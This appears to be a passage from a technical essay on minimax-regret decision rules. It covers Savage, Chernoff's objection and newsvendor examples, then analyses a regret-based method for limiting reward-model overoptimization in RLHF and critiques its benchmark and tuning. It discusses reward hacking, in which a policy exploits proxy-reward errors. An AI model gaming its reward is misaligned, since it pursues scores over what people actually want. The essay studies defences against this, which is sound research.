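Suppose a stranger offers an even bet of $1. Maximizing worst-case value means declining, because accepting could lead to a $1 loss. Both choices have a worst-case regret of $1, since declining could mean missing a $1 win. Tossing a fair coin to decide lowers the worst-case expected regret to 50 cents.

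### Savage's rule and its defect

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the regret rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, argues that worst-case value is too pessimistic and can ignore even extensive evidence. One example there comes from Hodges and Lehmann. A forecaster sees some tosses of a coin with an unknown chance p of heads, and then states a probability q that the next toss will be heads. The fine is (1 − q)² if it lands heads and q² if it lands tails, so the expected fine is

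(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

If q is ½, the expected fine is ¼ for every coin. Any other forecast could have a higher expected fine, so the worst-case-value rule gives ½ even after 90 heads in 100 tosses. The regret rule subtracts p(1 − p), the expected fine for someone who knew p, leaving only (q − p)². After 90 heads in 100 tosses it gives 0.86, the observed frequency shrunk slightly towards ½.

The regret rule has its own defect, which Savage credits Herman Chernoff with pointing out. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose a street vendor can sell ice cream or sandwiches tomorrow, then learns that soup is also possible. The table shows the profits and worst regrets.

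| | Sun | Rain | Worst profit | Worst regret without soup | Worst regret with soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Sandwiches | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Soup | 0 | 9 | 0 | – | 8 |

A vendor who must pick one product and follows the regret rule sells ice cream if soup isn't an option, but sandwiches if it is. The worst-case-value rule picks sandwiches both times, because adding soup doesn't change the worst profit from ice cream or sandwiches.

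Savage replied that the regret rule is a rule of thumb for cases where the probabilities are too vague to use, and that nobody claims it finds the best option. But in the 1971 preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics.

Regret guarantees depend on the available options too. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally transfer to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the underlying utilities does.

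### Regret can call for a bolder choice

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, compared worst-case value and worst-case regret for a newspaper seller who buys each copy for 0.1 and sells it for 2. Estimated demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the seller allows for any distribution within Wasserstein distance 10 of that estimate.

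| Rule | Copies ordered | Worst expected profit | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| Worst-case value | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

Guarding against the worst value raises the worst expected profit by only 0.21 but increases the worst regret by almost half. Because an unsold copy costs 0.1 and a missed sale costs 1.9, a seller who guards against regret orders more copies than one who uses no protection, and the order grows as demand becomes more uncertain.

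Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call it paradoxical that a robust method can produce a more optimistic decision than an unprotected one. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether protection makes the decision more or less optimistic should depend on the payoffs, and that when newspapers are expensive, a seller following the regret rule orders fewer copies as uncertainty grows. Their reply is reasonable for a newspaper seller, who may have underestimated demand as easily as overestimated it, but it is less reassuring for a learned objective, because optimization selects overestimates.

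The regret rule often changes the decision little or not at all. If the unprotected optimum is unique and the cost is smooth, applying the rule over a small ball of radius δ moves the decision by much less than δ, while DRO typically moves it in proportion to δ. For quadratic costs, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the unprotected decision minimizes worst-case regret at every radius. The earlier bakery with squared costs would therefore still bake the average recorded demand.

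### Two responses and an error budget

For RLHF, Wang and colleagues start from an ambiguity set over reward distributions. Only the average reward of each response affects a policy's value, so the set reduces to the condition that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the scores sum to at most a budget δ over all responses.

Suppose a prompt has two responses with scores of 1 and 0, the budget is 2, and the policy gives the first response with probability p. To make the policy's value as low as possible, an adversary spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of whichever response the policy gives more often. The worst value is

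p − 2 · max(p, 1 − p).

This equals −p when p is above ½ and 3p − 2 when it is below, so it is highest at p = ½.

The adversary can maximize regret in two ways. Raising the second reward by 2 makes the true rewards 1 and 2, so the policy loses 1 whenever it gives the first response, for a regret of p. Raising the first reward by 2 makes them 3 and 0, for a regret of 3(1 − p). The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = ¾.

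| Policy | Value if the scores are right | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75–25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50–50 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

At any budget δ above 1, the gap between the scores, the worst-case-value policy splits 50–50 regardless of which response scores higher. The worst-case-regret policy gives the first response with probability ½ + 1/(2δ), which falls gradually from 1 at δ = 1 towards ½ as δ grows. Below a budget of 1, both policies always give the first response.

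Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true value is at least as high as the worst-case-value policy's, for any number of responses. But overoptimization tends to find responses that the reward model ranks wrongly. If the first response is really worth 1 and the second 2, the 75–25 policy averages 1.25 and the 50–50 policy averages 1.5.

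Chernoff's objection applies here too. Suppose we add a third response with a score of −0.25. The adversary can raise its reward by 2, to 1.75, and a policy that never gives this response then has a regret of 1.75 − p. Setting this equal to the regret of p from the second response gives p = 0.875. The regret policy never gives the third response, but adding it changes the split between the other two from 75–25 to 87.5–12.5.

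Another difficulty is that the budget treats all responses to a prompt alike, however much data covers each one. Wang and colleagues therefore also analyse a set that allows larger errors where data are thin. It weights each response's error by that response's share of the data and limits the weighted total to ε. Suppose a standard answer with a score of 1 makes up 99.9% of the data, an unusual answer with a score of 1.5 makes up the rest, and ε is 0.01. The unusual answer's score could then be wrong by as much as 10 in either direction.

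If nothing else limits the policy, guarding against the worst value means giving the unusual answer one time in a thousand. Guarding against the worst regret means giving it 52.5% of the time, because missing an answer worth 11.5 would be about as bad as giving one worth −8.5. If the standard answer is better, Wang and colleagues' regret bounds are about 0.02 for the worst-case-value policy and 20 for the regret policy. Wang and colleagues emphasize the opposite case, in which the regret policy has the tighter bound because the plausible policies resemble each other and most of their exposure to error cancels.

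A third criterion is the worst-case improvement over a fixed policy. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) compares against the policy from the previous round, and Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model compares against the reference policy. In the example with two responses, any move away from the comparison policy could be a mistake, so the policy would not change.

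### From regret to a bonus

In general, minimizing worst-case regret under the budget δ means maximizing

Σᵢ πᵢ rᵢ − maxᵢ (rᵢ − δπᵢ),

where rᵢ is the score of response i and πᵢ its probability. The response with the highest rᵢ − δπᵢ scores well but has little probability for its score, and it is the one whose reward the adversary would raise. Giving that response slightly more often increases the first term at the rate rᵢ and reduces the second at the rate δ. For any other response, only the first term changes. The objective therefore has the same gradient as ordinary training in which one response gets a bonus of δ.

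In the example, if the policy gives the first response 90% of the time, the second response gets the bonus. The rewards become 1 and 2, and training shifts towards the second response. If the policy gives the first response 60% of the time, the first response gets the bonus, the rewards become 3 and 0, and training shifts back. The two shifts balance at 75%. Worst-case value would instead subtract δ from the reward of the most common response, whatever its score.

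A language model has far too many possible responses to find the one that should get the bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth version, which spreads the bonus over several responses, and estimate it from a group of G sampled answers. If sₖ is answer k's share of the group's total probability, the bonus is

δG · Eₖ / Σⱼ (Eⱼ/sⱼ), where Eₖ = exp((rₖ − δsₖ)/τ).

Here δ is a rescaled budget, and τ determines how widely the bonus spreads. The rest of the training code is ordinary GRPO, and the extra computation is negligible.

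Using shares in place of the original probabilities relies on a rough assumption that the sampled answers are about equally likely. With 16 equally likely answers, equal scores and a budget of 40, each answer gets a bonus of 2.5. But if the least likely answer has a share of one in a million, τ is 2 and the scores differ by at most 4, no answer can get a bonus above 0.005. Whole answers can easily differ in probability by more than a factor of a million, especially if their lengths differ. The size of the bonus in practice may therefore depend on details of the code that the formula leaves out.

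The KL divergence enters only through the budget, which in the final version is α times a recent average of the KL estimate. Wang and colleagues justify this with an inequality that holds for any positive λ:

average error under π ≤ (1/λ) · [ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(λ · error)] ].

The second term depends only on the reference policy, so it is treated as a constant. But rare, large errors determine its size, and those hardly affect a reward model's measured accuracy. With heavy-tailed errors the term is infinite.

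The method belongs partly to the estimation stage and partly to the decision stage. The budget is a claim about how wrong the scores may be, which a statistician could report even if no decision followed. Wang and colleagues accordingly present the method as improving the reward signal instead of restricting the policy. But the bonus depends on how often the current policy gives each answer, so nobody could include it in a reported score. By the earlier test, the bonus belongs to the decision stage, like the KL penalty, although it can push the policy towards rare answers that the KL penalty would discourage.

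### The benchmark

The comparison of PPO with ensembles in the previous section comes from a larger benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. They had fine-tuned the proxy, a reward model with about 184 million parameters, on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, which served as the gold standard. The proxy agreed with the gold standard on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each run had 300 updates, with an evaluation every five updates on 512 held-out prompts. The table gives the highest gold reward, measured as the improvement over the starting policy and averaged over five seeds, and the KL divergence at that point.

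| Method | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, final version | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, no protection | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO, no protection | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to a single answer | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Behaviour-supported regularization | 0.96 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 44.7 |
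| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Five safeguards, including three that had done well in their developers' own tests, peaked below both unprotected methods. The simpler version of the regret method did too, so guarding against worst-case regret instead of worst-case value was not enough by itself to beat ordinary training. The final version also spreads the bonus and lets the budget grow with the KL divergence, and Wang and colleagues found that both changes helped.

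The simpler version is also the fairer comparison for worst-case value, which used a fixed budget. Worst-case regret still does better, 1.17 to 0.79. The larger gap, 1.43 to 0.79, partly reflects the other two improvements.

The regret method's advantage depended on the proxy. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed much more alike because little error was left to guard against. With the small proxy before fine-tuning, which agreed on 73.6% of pairs, overoptimization was more severe and the methods differed more.

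### Tuning and the missing KL penalty

Wang and colleagues report tuning only the regret method. For the final version they tried five values of α and four of τ, and they used the gold model to help choose among them, though it never supplied a training reward. The α they chose, 10, was the largest they tried. The baselines ran at fixed settings.

This matters most for the methods that scored below ordinary training. With a budget of zero, the worst-case-value method is the same as GRPO, which reached 1.27, so a search that included very small budgets should have found a setting about that good. The score of 0.79 shows that the chosen budget was too large for this problem, but not how well worst-case value can do. InfoRM's penalty, which had a fixed weight of 0.01, would also have left ordinary training unchanged at a weight of zero.

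Some baselines also differed from the published methods. Miao and colleagues use InfoRM as the reward model itself, but in this benchmark the policy trained on the ordinary proxy's score minus a penalty from a separate InfoRM model. The ensembles consisted of five small language encoders of different kinds, while the single proxy was fine-tuned from an existing reward model. Weaker ensemble members could explain why even their plain mean did worse than the single proxy.

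None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the benchmark leaves out the most common safeguard, alone or combined with the others. Coste and colleagues' ensembles had worked best with a small KL penalty. It is unclear whether a penalty would have changed the ranking at the top. If it only acts like early stopping, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the peaks would have stayed about the same. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests, however, it improved results even though every run stopped at a well-chosen point. A similar gain could have brought GRPO with a penalty close to 1.43, or raised the regret method further.
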